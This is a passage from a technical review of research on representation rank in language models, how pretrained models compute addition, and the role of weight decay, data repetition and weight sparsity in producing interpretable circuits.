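Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) looked for compression in the activations of two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They recorded the last layer's activations at the end of many text sequences and calculated their effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions they use.

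The effective rank followed a similar pattern in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It collapsed at the start of training, grew two- to threefold, and then fell again. This second fall resembles compression in a toy network, but it is not always the last change. The rank may have begun to grow again late in the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. Among the later 1-billion-parameter checkpoints that the researchers fine-tuned, those with more pretraining also had a higher rank.

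They also measured a kind of memorization in the Pythia models by comparing each model's predictions with how often phrases occur in its training data. The match became closer while the rank was growing, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on factual questions rose mostly during compression. These results parallel the toy phases better than a falling rank alone, but the memorization measure covers the statistics of mostly short phrases, not copies of individual texts. Since the match barely declined, the models did not seem to be discarding what they had learned about those phrases.

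Compression also left useful information spread over many more directions than in the toy modular-addition network, which needs only its ten main directions. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, its accuracy on science questions dropped from 97.0% to 15.5%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 96.6%.

The researchers reproduced the growth and later fall in rank in a simple linear model trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. The effect requires some tokens to be much more common than others, and the model to have fewer internal dimensions than tokens. The model's representations first spread out to separate the common tokens, then have to reuse their strongest directions for the rare ones. When the researchers made all tokens equally common or removed the limit on dimensions, the compression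 disappeared. This explanation does not rely on weight decay, although the researchers caution that their findings on the large models are mainly correlational.

Compressed activations also don't necessarily mean compressed weights, since the attention matrices of the released OLMo-2-1B stayed nearly full rank. Han and colleagues varied weight decay, but they measured the weights of trained models, not how the dimension of the activations changed between checkpoints.

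## How pretrained language models do addition

Addition is the closest match between toy networks and pretrained language models. In the models below, every number up to at least 360 is a single token. Like a toy network, a model therefore receives 36 and 59 as two arbitrary symbols and outputs 95 as a third. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so an experimenter can test them all. Researchers have described the computation as waves combined by rotation and as a loose collection of partial rules, two descriptions that sound opposed.

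### Rough size and last digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model. They fine-tuned it for 50 epochs on about 27,400 addition questions, and it then answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. They calculated how much each layer added to the score of every candidate answer, and rewrote those contributions as sums of waves. Slow waves raised the scores of all numbers near the right answer. Fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raised the scores of all numbers with the right remainder, such as all even numbers when the answer was even.

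In 36 + 59, the slow waves give a rough estimate of 95, and the fast waves supply the last digit. One number is even and the other odd, so the sum is odd. The numbers leave remainders of 1 and 4 when divided by 5, so the sum is a multiple of 5. That leaves 85, 95, 105 and so on, and only 95 is close to the estimate. The answer is still correct if the estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate is 101, however, 105 is closer than 95, and the answer is ten too high.

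Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of the addition errors of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, were multiples of ten, as were all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This pattern would fit a model that computes the last digit of a sum separately from its rough size, but a forgotten carry would also produce errors of ten, so the pattern alone doesn't establish the mechanism. In 2025, Anthropic traced addition in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and described a similar split, with one path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit.

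To test the split directly, Zhou and colleagues filtered slow or fast waves out of the attention layers, the neuron layers, or both:

| Waves removed | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 0.007 |
| Slow, from attention | 99.1% | 0.035 |
| Fast, from neurons | 98.1% | 0.121 |
| Fast, from attention | 78.4% | 0.594 |
| Slow, from neurons | 35.9% | 2.140 |
| Fast, from both | 27.1% | 1.860 |
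| Slow, from both | 5.9% | 4.084 |

Removing the low-frequency Fourier components from the MLP layers left the last digit of the model's answer correct but made the answer wrong by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the high-frequency components from the attention layers caused errors of less than 6. So the MLP layers mostly determine the answer's approximate size, and the attention layers mostly determine its last digit.

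Zhou and colleagues conclude that the filters in the second and third rows do not affect performance. That is roughly true of accuracy, but the loss rises about fivefold and seventeenfold, respectively, so the parts of GPT-2-XL that they treat as unimportant evidently help the model somewhat. In the main toy network of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, removing everything outside the key frequencies lowered the loss.

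### Waves that come from pretraining

The same researchers trained GPT-2-XL on the addition questions from random starting weights for 500 epochs. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were off by one or two. They found no high-frequency waves in it. A smaller GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached 54%. When they gave the small model the number embeddings of a pretrained model and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

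This result does not fit well with the popular explanation of clean toy networks, because hundreds of passes through a small dataset did not produce the waves and pretraining on ordinary text did. But it is a better test of repetition than of weight decay, because Zhou and colleagues do not state the weight decay coefficient λ. With their batch size and learning rate, the long run had about 856,000 steps and a cumulative decay of about 43 times λ. At λ = 1 that would be about 43, close to the 40 of the standard toy recipe, but at PyTorch's default of 0.01 it would be only 0.43.

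The fine-tuned model got far less weight decay during fine-tuning. Even λ = 1 would have given a total of only 0.43, so decay in that phase can't have done much to clean the model up.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. The paper describes how the models store each number a using nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The cosines and sines place the number on four circles, and the linear term a stretches the circles into a helix.

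The model then adds two numbers by adding their angles, as in the Clock algorithm. On the circle with period 10, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart. The number 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees, which add up to 540, or 180 after a full turn, where all numbers ending in 5 sit. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, where only 95 sits. But neighbours on this circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 2 degrees is enough to give the wrong number, while on the circle with period 10 an error of almost 18 degrees still gives the right last digit.

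Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because of this tolerance. They fitted a straight line to the numbers in GPT-J. The line explained 99.7% of the variance, but adding along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J itself got more than 80% of those sums right.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on one sum, replaced its activity at the first number with activity from a different sum, and measured how much the score of the other sum's answer rose. Copying the full activity raised the score by 8.34. Copying only the nine-quantity helix fit raised it by 7.21, 86% as much, while copying the nine strongest directions in the activity raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

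The helix fit worked less well on other tasks. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, the fit recovered only 66% of the effect, and the nine strongest directions recovered more. The model apparently stores information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

They also traced the steps inside GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the end of the question. Neuron layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. The researchers could not determine how the middle-layer neurons carry out the rotation, though they suspect the neurons use the same trigonometric identities as toy networks. Nanda and colleagues had a similar gap at the same step in their toy network, so the gap isn't unique to large models.

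GPT-J's errors fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were ten too low and 28% were ten too high. Answers that were ten too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry, so Kantamneni and Tegmark reject missed carries as the cause. They point instead to the model's final scores for possible answers, which rise and fall with a period of ten.

The fit for the sum was weaker in Llama 3.1-8B than in the other two models, even though Llama is by far the most accurate of the three. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably also uses other methods.

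### Neurons as partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied some of the same models and reached a conclusion that sounds very different. They argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. They mainly studied Llama 3-8B and repeated the analysis on Llama 3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

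They first found the parts of the model that matter for addition. Six attention heads and the neuron layers were enough to keep the right answer's score at 97% of its normal level, where 0% is the score with every component replaced by its average. They then ranked the neurons in each of 16 later layers by their effect on the answer and kept the top 200 per layer, about 1.5%.

Plotting a neuron's activity for every pair of numbers up to 300 often revealed a simple rule. One neuron promoted answers in the 250s. Another responded when either number left a remainder of 2 after division by 5. An invented example shows how three such rules could settle 36 + 59, with each rule adding one point to every answer that fits it:

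| Candidate answer | 85 | 90 | 94 | 95 | 97 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 90 and 99 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Odd | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiple of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

No single rule knows the answer, but 95 is the only candidate that fits all three.

Nikankin and colleagues labelled neurons automatically. A neuron got a rule's label if the questions that activated it most overlapped by at least 60% with the questions to which the rule applies. They labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons this way. That figure depends on the list of rules, which was long and included overlapping ranges, remainders for eleven divisors and digit patterns. A neuron could match several rules. The researchers chose the 60% threshold by judging false matches by hand, because there was no independent record of what each neuron does.

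The labels predict what happens when neurons are removed. Switching off all neurons with a given label lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions to which that label's rule applies, and by less on other questions. Accuracy did not fall further partly because several rules apply to every question.

When the model got a question wrong, it had slightly more relevant neurons on average than when it got one right, but they contributed less to the right answer. This looks like many imprecise contributions that were too weak in total to produce the right answer. A precise rule that covered every pair of numbers should not fail this way.

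### Are these the same mechanism?

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. In a single neuron, a wave with period 2 looks like a response to odd numbers, a wave with period 5 looks like a response to multiples of 5, and the crest of a slow wave resembles a response to numbers between 90 and 99. Each neuron in a clean toy network also supplies only part of the answer, and a researcher could reasonably call one that responds to numbers roughly four apart a heuristic. A list of what individual neurons respond to therefore cannot rule out an algorithm. Whether there is one depends on whether the neurons together follow a simple formula for every pair of numbers.

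*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found evidence about how groups of neurons in Llama 3.1-8B do addition. The researchers used ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" In layer 18, they identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, whose output feeds the directions that carry the sum. The neurons fell into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a cluster, each neuron pushes the model's activity in its own direction on a circle. For 18 + 4, the researchers plotted these pushes in four clusters, and in each one the combined push pointed at roughly the angle for 22.

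On this evidence, a single neuron seems to apply a rule of thumb, while the cluster as a whole performs something close to a rotation. Two of the 28 neurons deal only with whether numbers are odd or even. Switching off these two alone shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers.

These experiments also help explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Neurons in Llama multiply two signals, as the trigonometric identities require. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one signal that varied with the first number and another that varied with the second. But in plain addition, both signals in every neuron already mixed the two numbers, so the match to the identities is still incomplete.

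Part of the disagreement remains. Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as only part of the mechanism, and some of the rules they found don't match any of the helix's four periods. For example, one neuron that mattered for subtraction responded to multiples of 8. A description based on rotation leaves such neurons unexplained, while the heuristics account can add a rule for them. The heuristics account therefore covers more of the network, but it loses the short description that makes a solution clean.

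### How clean is the addition circuit?

Some of the tests on pretrained models resemble those on the toy network closely enough to set side by side:

| Measure | Toy network (Nanda and colleagues) | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fit the account | 433 of 512, each with one frequency | 91% of the top 3,200 in Llama 3-8B, with many kinds of rule (Nikankin and colleagues) |
| Variance in answer scores explained | 95%, with five cosines | no matching figure |
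| Neurons replaced by fitted formulas | loss rises by 3% | about 75% of performance kept in GPT-J (Kantamneni and Tegmark) |
| Everything outside the account removed | loss falls by 70% | accuracy falls from 95% to 86%, in one layer of Llama 3.1-8B (Feucht and colleagues) |

The two percentages in the first row have different bases, so they don't show that the pretrained model is at least as clean as the toy network. The toy figure is a share of every neuron in the network, while the Llama figure is a share of only the neurons that the researchers had already selected for their importance, and it includes those that match any rule on a long list.

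The third row is the fairest comparison because in both cases researchers replaced real activity with a formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 4,587 neurons, about 1% of those in GPT-J, and replaced all the others with their averages. The model still answered about 80% of the questions it had previously got right. When they also replaced the inputs to the kept neurons with formulas, the model retained roughly three quarters of that performance, or about 60% of the original questions. This description is less accurate than the toy network's, and it is much longer because each formula had up to 27 adjustable numbers.

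In the last row, Feucht and colleagues switched off all the other neurons in layer 18 but left the rest of the model intact, so attention and the other layers could still supply information that the account leaves out. Most of the accuracy was lost on sums of two large numbers, and the researchers think they missed some neurons with long periods. The test on toy networks is much harsher. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports another example, in which small networks trained on modular arithmetic kept their solution when the neurons' activity was reduced to its average and five waves.

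Kantamneni and Tegmark's 75% and the 97% that Nikankin and colleagues report for their addition circuit measure different things. The circuit test keeps the real activity of the selected components, whatever it contains, so a high score means that the researchers found where the computation happens. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead replaced activity with a formula, which tests whether they know what the model computes. By that test, the pretrained models' solutions are clearly less clean than the toy network's.

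### What besides cleanup could explain the mess

Pretrained models differ from the toy networks in many ways, so missing weight decay or repetition may not explain why they add differently.

Morwani and colleagues' theory that waves are the most compact solution relies on the symmetry of modular addition. Ordinary addition has no wraparound, so a network also has to represent size, and no one has proved that waves alone are the most compact solution. The mixture of a straight line and circles might be close to the best solution for ordinary sums.

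Months and weekdays wrap around, so they match the toy task more closely. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-8B first adds months as ordinary numbers (six plus August is 14) and only later converts 14 to February, rather than using a circle with 12 steps. When they copied the relevant activity from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model output that intermediate number, or the number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The same neurons handled months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The model must fit many skills into its weights, and here it reuses one circuit where a toy network trained only on months would probably have learned a different one.

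Those 28 shared neurons are among the tidiest parts of the model, so reuse does not always make a network messier. But the number embeddings are also used for dates, prices, page numbers and other text, which could add structure unrelated to addition. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were specific to it, so the rest were also used for at least one other arithmetic operation.

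*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the tokenizer determines whether waves appear in models trained on addition from scratch. If the answer is several tokens long, the model has to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, which leads to circles. If the answer is one token, several strategies work, and which one appears depends on the optimizer. The from-scratch models of Zhou and colleagues had one-token answers, so models trained with other optimizers or ways of splitting numbers might develop the fast waves that theirs lacked. Nikankin and colleagues caution that their conclusions might not apply to models that read numbers digit by digit, which need extra steps to combine the digits.

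GPT-J and the toy network also differ in size and accuracy. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each, while the toy network has one layer of 512, so GPT-J can spread a computation over many layers and neurons. It also gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. Some of the messiness in its solution may be there because it has only partly learned addition, so a fair comparison would use equally accurate models.

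There are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so trillions of tokens of training text probably repeat many of them, even in a single pass. For small sums, pretraining may therefore be closer to the toy networks' training on repeated examples than to training on fresh data, which makes the difference in repetition smaller than it looks.

Checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B provide some evidence about cleanup. Nikankin and colleagues analysed the model from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which it was good at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The neurons with the model's final rules appeared gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, they accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution from all rule-following neurons, and the rest came from neurons that later lost their role. So there was some pruning, but no sign of a new mechanism replacing an older one, as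 happens with memorized answers in the toy network. A replacement could have happened before step 23,000. The researchers did not vary weight decay, so the pruning may have had causes other than weight decay.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Separating these causes would take a set of models that share one architecture, one tokenizer and one task. The numbers could run from 0 to 999, which gives a million possible sums. Three things would vary independently:

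- whether a model trains only on addition or on addition mixed with ordinary text
- whether it sees a few thousand sums many times or draws from nearly all of them
- how strong the weight decay is

The researchers would train every model on the same total number of addition examples and compare the models at equal accuracy on sums held out from all of them. They would fit one formula for ordinary addition, with slow and fast waves, to each model's scores. They would then report how much of the variance the formula explains and how accurate the model remains when everything outside the formula is removed. They could also add a simple measure from *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), which counts a frequency as present when its strength is more than twice that of a random baseline.

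If models trained only on addition learned clean solutions at every level of weight decay and data repetition, while models also trained on text did not, the most likely cause of the messy solutions would be the other skills those models learn. If models trained with text learned cleaner solutions as weight decay rose, at the same accuracy on addition, a lack of cleanup would explain at least part of the messiness. If even the addition-only models stayed messy under heavy weight decay and many repetitions, the toy network's clean solution would probably be due more to the symmetry of modular addition than to its training recipe. Studies of pretrained models cannot separate these explanations because they examine finished models, which differ from the toy network in all these ways at once.

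## Adding repetition, heavy decay or sparsity to language-model training

Researchers have added parts of the toy-network recipe to language-model training, usually for reasons unrelated to interpretability. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. If that continues, developers will have to train on the same text many times and will need ways to keep models from memorizing it. The paper's experiments therefore combine a small dataset, many passes and heavy weight decay, as the toy experiments do.

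### Heavy decay on repeated text

Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only about 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of λ = 0.1, additional passes over the data lowered the loss on unseen text at first and then raised it, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models didn't solve the problem, since the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter model. The best loss on unseen text under this recipe was about 3.75.

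They then tuned λ, the learning rate and the number of passes together for each model size. The best λ was 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the 300-million-parameter model (over 16 passes), and 3.2 for the two largest (over 8 passes). With these settings, the loss fell steadily as models grew. It was 3.57 at 300 million parameters, and they extrapolated that it would approach 3.43 for an extremely large model.

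With heavy decay, the training and validation losses both fell more slowly at first, then dropped quickly near the end and finished below those of the best run with λ = 0.1. The two plotted runs also differ in learning rate and number of passes, but Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern when they raised only λ.

Both losses fell late in these runs. This resembles grokking, except that a grokking network fits its training examples first and generalizes later. Kim and colleagues connect the pattern to earlier work on optimization, including that of D'Angelo and colleagues, who argued that weight decay raises the effective learning rate and makes updates noisier until the learning rate comes down. The learning rate falls to zero by the end of these runs, so the schedule is a more likely explanation for the late progress than a cleanup phase.

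*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the dataset further, to 100 million unique tokens. A model with 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.88 after 8 passes with λ = 0.1, and 3.42 after 16 passes with λ = 1.6. The improvement can't be attributed to decay alone, because the first recipe used a fixed learning rate of 0.0002 and the second a tuned one of 0.001. The search that produced the second recipe started at λ = 0.8 for this model, so it didn't test the default λ of 0.1 with the better learning rate.

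The best λ again depended on model size and the amount of data. With 100 million tokens, it ranged from 0.4 for a model with 72 million parameters to 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion. With 400 million tokens, it was 0.1 for the smallest model and 0.8 for the largest. The smallest model also did best with 0.1, the usual default, on 300 million tokens, but its best runs on 300 and 400 million tokens both used 64 passes over the data and a learning rate of 0.01, which is very high for a language model.

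Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained a 600-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens for 120 passes. With weight decay λ = 0.1, the validation loss started to rise after roughly 28 passes. Raising λ to 0.5 increased average accuracy on six benchmarks from 46.8% to 50.0%.

### Similar decay, far fewer passes

These runs can be compared with the standard toy recipe by their cumulative decay. The totals below are this report's own calculations from the published batch sizes and learning-rate schedules. They assume that the decay at each step is λ times the learning rate, as in PyTorch.

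| Run | Passes | λ | Shrinkage per step at the peak | Cumulative decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network (Nanda and colleagues) | 40,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 40 |
| 300 million parameters, default λ (Kim and colleagues) | 8 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.3 |
| 300 million, tuned (Kim and colleagues) | 16 | 1.6 | 0.48% | 31 |
| 1.4 billion, tuned (Kim and colleagues) | 8 | 3.2 | 0.32% | 10 |
| 257 million, default λ (Xu and colleagues) | 8 | 0.1 | 0.002% | 0.06 |
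| 257 million, tuned (Xu and colleagues) | 16 | 1.6 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 72 million, tuned, 400 million tokens (Xu and colleagues) | 64 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 92 |
| 600 million, stronger decay (Gao and colleagues) | 120 | 0.5 | 0.015% | 6 |

Most of the tuned runs shrink their weights at least as fast per step as the toy network. Their total decay is also in the same range as the toy network's, which had reached 14 by the end of cleanup. Tuning for the lowest loss therefore leads to amounts of decay similar to the toy network's when text is repeated, but it did not in the one-pass experiments of Han and colleagues.

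The language models still make hundreds or thousands of times fewer passes over their data than the toy network, so their final weights reflect updates from far fewer passes. In the toy network, AdamW's moving average of updates reaches back about 1,000 passes. In the tuned model with 300 million parameters, the final weights come mostly from about the last four passes, even after allowing for the falling learning rate. The language models' small batches also add noise that the toy network's training doesn't have.

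More passes call for more decay. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, searched for the best settings at 110 combinations of model size, dataset size and number of passes. They used a different optimizer, Muon, so their values of λ are not comparable with those above, but the trends are still informative. For U unique tokens, N parameters and R passes, the best value of ηλ (the learning rate times λ) was proportional to

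U^(−1.014) · N^(0.273) · R^(0.120)

At a fixed batch size, the number of steps is proportional to U · R. If the schedules have the same shape, multiplying the number of steps by the best weight decay gives a best cumulative decay proportional to U^(−0.014) · N^(0.273) · R^(1.120). Doubling the amount of text leaves this total almost unchanged, while doubling the number of passes multiplies it by about 2.2. For a fixed number of passes, this agrees with Wang and Aitchison's rule for choosing λ.

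Baron and colleagues mostly used 2 to 64 passes, with a few runs of 128 and 256 passes on 25 million tokens. The highest counts come from models that learn to fill in masked words, which Xu and colleagues trained for 500 to 800 passes. With λ = 0.1, their 257-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss, 3.60, at pass 483. But each pass masks a different random selection of words, so the model rarely sees exactly the same input twice. Even these runs used only about a fiftieth as many passes as the toy network.

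### How much of the improvement comes from decay

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) provide a more controlled comparison in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes, and kept the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed when they changed λ. They then estimated how much higher the loss was than if every repeated token had been new.

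In the simplest version of their formula, this extra loss is

P · R · N/U

where R is now the number of extra passes after the first, N the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens, and P a constant fitted to the data. For a model with 400 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, N/U is 2. Four passes give an extra loss of 6P, and sixteen give 30P. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered P by about 70%, so sixteen passes would cost about as much as 9P under weak decay. A more detailed version of the formula fits better, and in that version each additional pass does more damage than the one before.

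This is good evidence that decay itself reduces overfitting on repeated text, but it doesn't show that only decay can. When Gao and colleagues kept λ at 0.1 and added dropout, randomly switching off 10% of the activity in the neuron layers, average benchmark accuracy rose to 51.3%, higher than with stronger decay. In the toy experiments, dropout also produced accurate networks, but they were much less sparse than those trained with decay. Language models with similar benchmark scores might also differ in sparsity, depending on which regularizer the developer chose.

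Further experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that heavy decay helps because the text repeats. They trained a 300-million-parameter model for 16 passes on the same 200 million tokens, but mixed in three times as much new text generated by another model of the same size. The best λ went back to 0.1, and the loss fell to 3.43, compared with 3.57 for heavy decay on the repeated text alone. This fits the toy results, where decay seems to be necessary on small datasets because they favor memorization. The generated text might also have helped by carrying information about the other model's predictions.

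Adding another regularizer to heavy decay can lower the loss further. Xu and colleagues added a second training objective in which the model predicts the next word with some of the earlier words hidden, so it can't rely on every detail of a familiar passage. This lowered the loss of their 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained with a weight decay of λ = 3.2, from 3.347 to 3.317. The smallest model improved by only 0.006. They use a simplified mathematical model to argue that hiding words discourages memorizing particular contexts. If that explains the improvement, heavy decay had not removed all the harmful memorization.

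Models trained with heavy decay also don't all make the same predictions. Kim and colleagues averaged the outputs of several models trained with different random starting weights and data orders. With 300-million-parameter models, the loss of the average approached 3.34 as they added more models, compared with 3.57 for a single model. The averages were best when each model was trained with half the λ and twice as many passes over the data as would be best for a single model. They suggest that more overfitted models may learn different useful features. These differences don't rule out clean solutions, since toy networks with different starting weights also end up with different key frequencies.

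### Why the training loss does not reach zero

The toy network's training loss ended below one millionth. The tuned language models have validation losses of roughly 3.3 to 3.6, or a geometric mean probability of about 3–4% for the correct next token. Their training losses should be lower, but near-zero losses would require memorizing the text almost word for word. The researchers chose the decay and the number of passes for the best predictions on unseen text, which means stopping well before that point.

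A language model can have enough capacity to memorize its training set, so limited capacity is not always the obstacle. At a loss of about 3.4, each token contains roughly 5 bits that the model can't predict, so memorizing 200 million tokens would take about a billion bits. Morris and colleagues estimate that models can store 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 300 million parameters has just enough capacity, and one with 1.4 billion has about five times what it needs. The larger model resembles the standard toy network in this respect, since the toy network also has several times the capacity it needs to memorize its training answers.

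The toy network's rule fits every training example, but no rule can determine every name, date and choice of words in 200 million tokens of web text. As in one-pass pretraining, the gradients therefore never fade, but here the text repeats, so they keep pushing the model to memorize it. Heavy decay can keep the memorizing weights small, but the gradients push against it throughout training.

Repeating ordinary text also has diminishing returns, whereas thousands of passes eventually bring the toy network to perfect accuracy. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) measured how much fresh text repeated text is worth, using models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and searching weight decay values (λ) from 0.1 to 1.6. For a dataset with 20 tokens per parameter, the paper's fitted formula implies that unlimited repetition helps a model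 with 30 million parameters about as much as adding 14 fresh datasets of the same size. For a model with 600 million parameters, the equivalent is only about 4.

These results give developers little reason to move to thousands of passes. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the formula of Lovelace and colleagues gave an optimum of 3 passes with a 2.2-billion-parameter model. A formula that treats repeated text as new gave 10 passes with a 700-million-parameter model. The researchers trained both, and the larger model predicted text better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 20.4 (lower is better). Models trained this way will probably continue to see each passage a few times or a few dozen times, unless the dataset is very small.

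### Repetition can help or damage a circuit

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) examined how repetition affects the circuits inside language models. The models were trained mostly on new text, with a small part of the data repeated many times. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, so that repeated text made up about 10% of training, a model with 800 million parameters performed only as well as one half its size.

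The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repetitions. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in this range, the repeated text is small enough to memorize but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity. Repetition especially harmed the model's copying and its induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. This is close to the opposite of the popular explanation, because repeated data weakened one of the few readable circuits that researchers know well in language models.

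*Emergent properties with repeated examples*, by Charton and Kempe, found that models trained repeatedly on a smaller set of examples could outperform models that saw a larger set only once, with the same number of training steps. This happened on three tasks: multiplication modulo 67, finding greatest common divisors, and computing the eigenvalues of matrices.

The difference may arise because the same rule covers both the repeated and the new mathematical examples, so each repetition gives the model another chance to find it. A repeated web page contains much that no rule predicts, so further passes mainly reward memorizing it. The two studies don't establish this explanation, because they also differ in model size, task and number of repetitions. Charton and Kempe measured accuracy, while Hernandez and colleagues examined induction heads but didn't test whether heavy decay would protect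 them. Repeating their experiment at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.6 would show whether decay preserves induction heads when the data encourages memorization.

### Holding most weights at zero

A more direct way to get simple circuits is to remove connections during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After each optimizer step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They also limited how many neurons could be active at once.

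Limiting how many weights can be nonzero is a stronger constraint than weight decay. Decay makes unneeded weights small, but with noisy batches they keep fluctuating around zero, and thousands of small weights can together have a noticeable effect. Setting a weight to exactly zero removes the connection, so a researcher tracing a signal can ignore it. Weight decay can indirectly favour sparsity when a network multiplies weights together, but it doesn't limit the number of connections.

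The OpenAI researchers wrote simple tasks to measure the result, such as deciding whether a string in a program should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it well after they replaced the activity of everything else with its average. At a similar pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

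The quotation-mark circuit, like the algorithm for modular addition, can be described in full, step by step. One early neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string. The model then predicts the matching mark.

However, the sparse models are not as fully clean as the toy network. The modular-addition formula accounts for almost everything the toy network does, while the quotation-mark circuit accounts for one narrow behaviour of a model that does many other things. A model with a small circuit for each of many tasks would be a large improvement over an ordinary language model, but we still wouldn't know how those circuits share weights and interact. Replacing the rest of the model with its average activations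 tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, but not whether the removed part contains leftovers.

In a model of fixed size, sparser weights made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off. The researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current hardware handles scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. They also struggled to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Early experiments linking a sparse model to an existing dense one might eventually lead to a way of explaining already trained models with less compute.

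These results weaken the claim that language is too complicated for readable circuits, at least on narrow tasks. They also show that a researcher can get such circuits by restricting connections directly, without thousands of passes through a few thousand examples. They provide little evidence about whether weight decay would have a similar effect, because the researchers imposed the sparsity themselves.

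### The missing experiment

The studies of repeated text report loss and benchmark accuracy. Researchers still need to measure how readable the circuits are in a language model trained for many passes with heavy decay. Lower overfitting does not show that the circuits are readable, because a network can generalize without becoming sparse, as the toy dropout networks did.

The models already in use for this research are small enough for such a test. Xu and colleagues report that even their longest runs with next-word prediction took less than a day on eight GPUs. An experimenter could train models with 257 million parameters in four ways:

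- many passes over 100 million tokens with λ = 0.1
- the same passes and learning rate with λ = 1.6
- the same passes with weak decay and enough dropout to reach a similar validation loss
- one pass over fresh text with weak decay, stopping at a similar validation loss

The experimenter could then apply the OpenAI researchers' method to each model and count the connections needed for the same set of tasks. The models compared should do these tasks equally well, which may require using checkpoints from before the end of training, since a weaker model might have a smaller circuit only because it had learned less. The experimenter could then test whether the smaller circuits were also easier to explain by replacing each circuit's activity with a stated formula.

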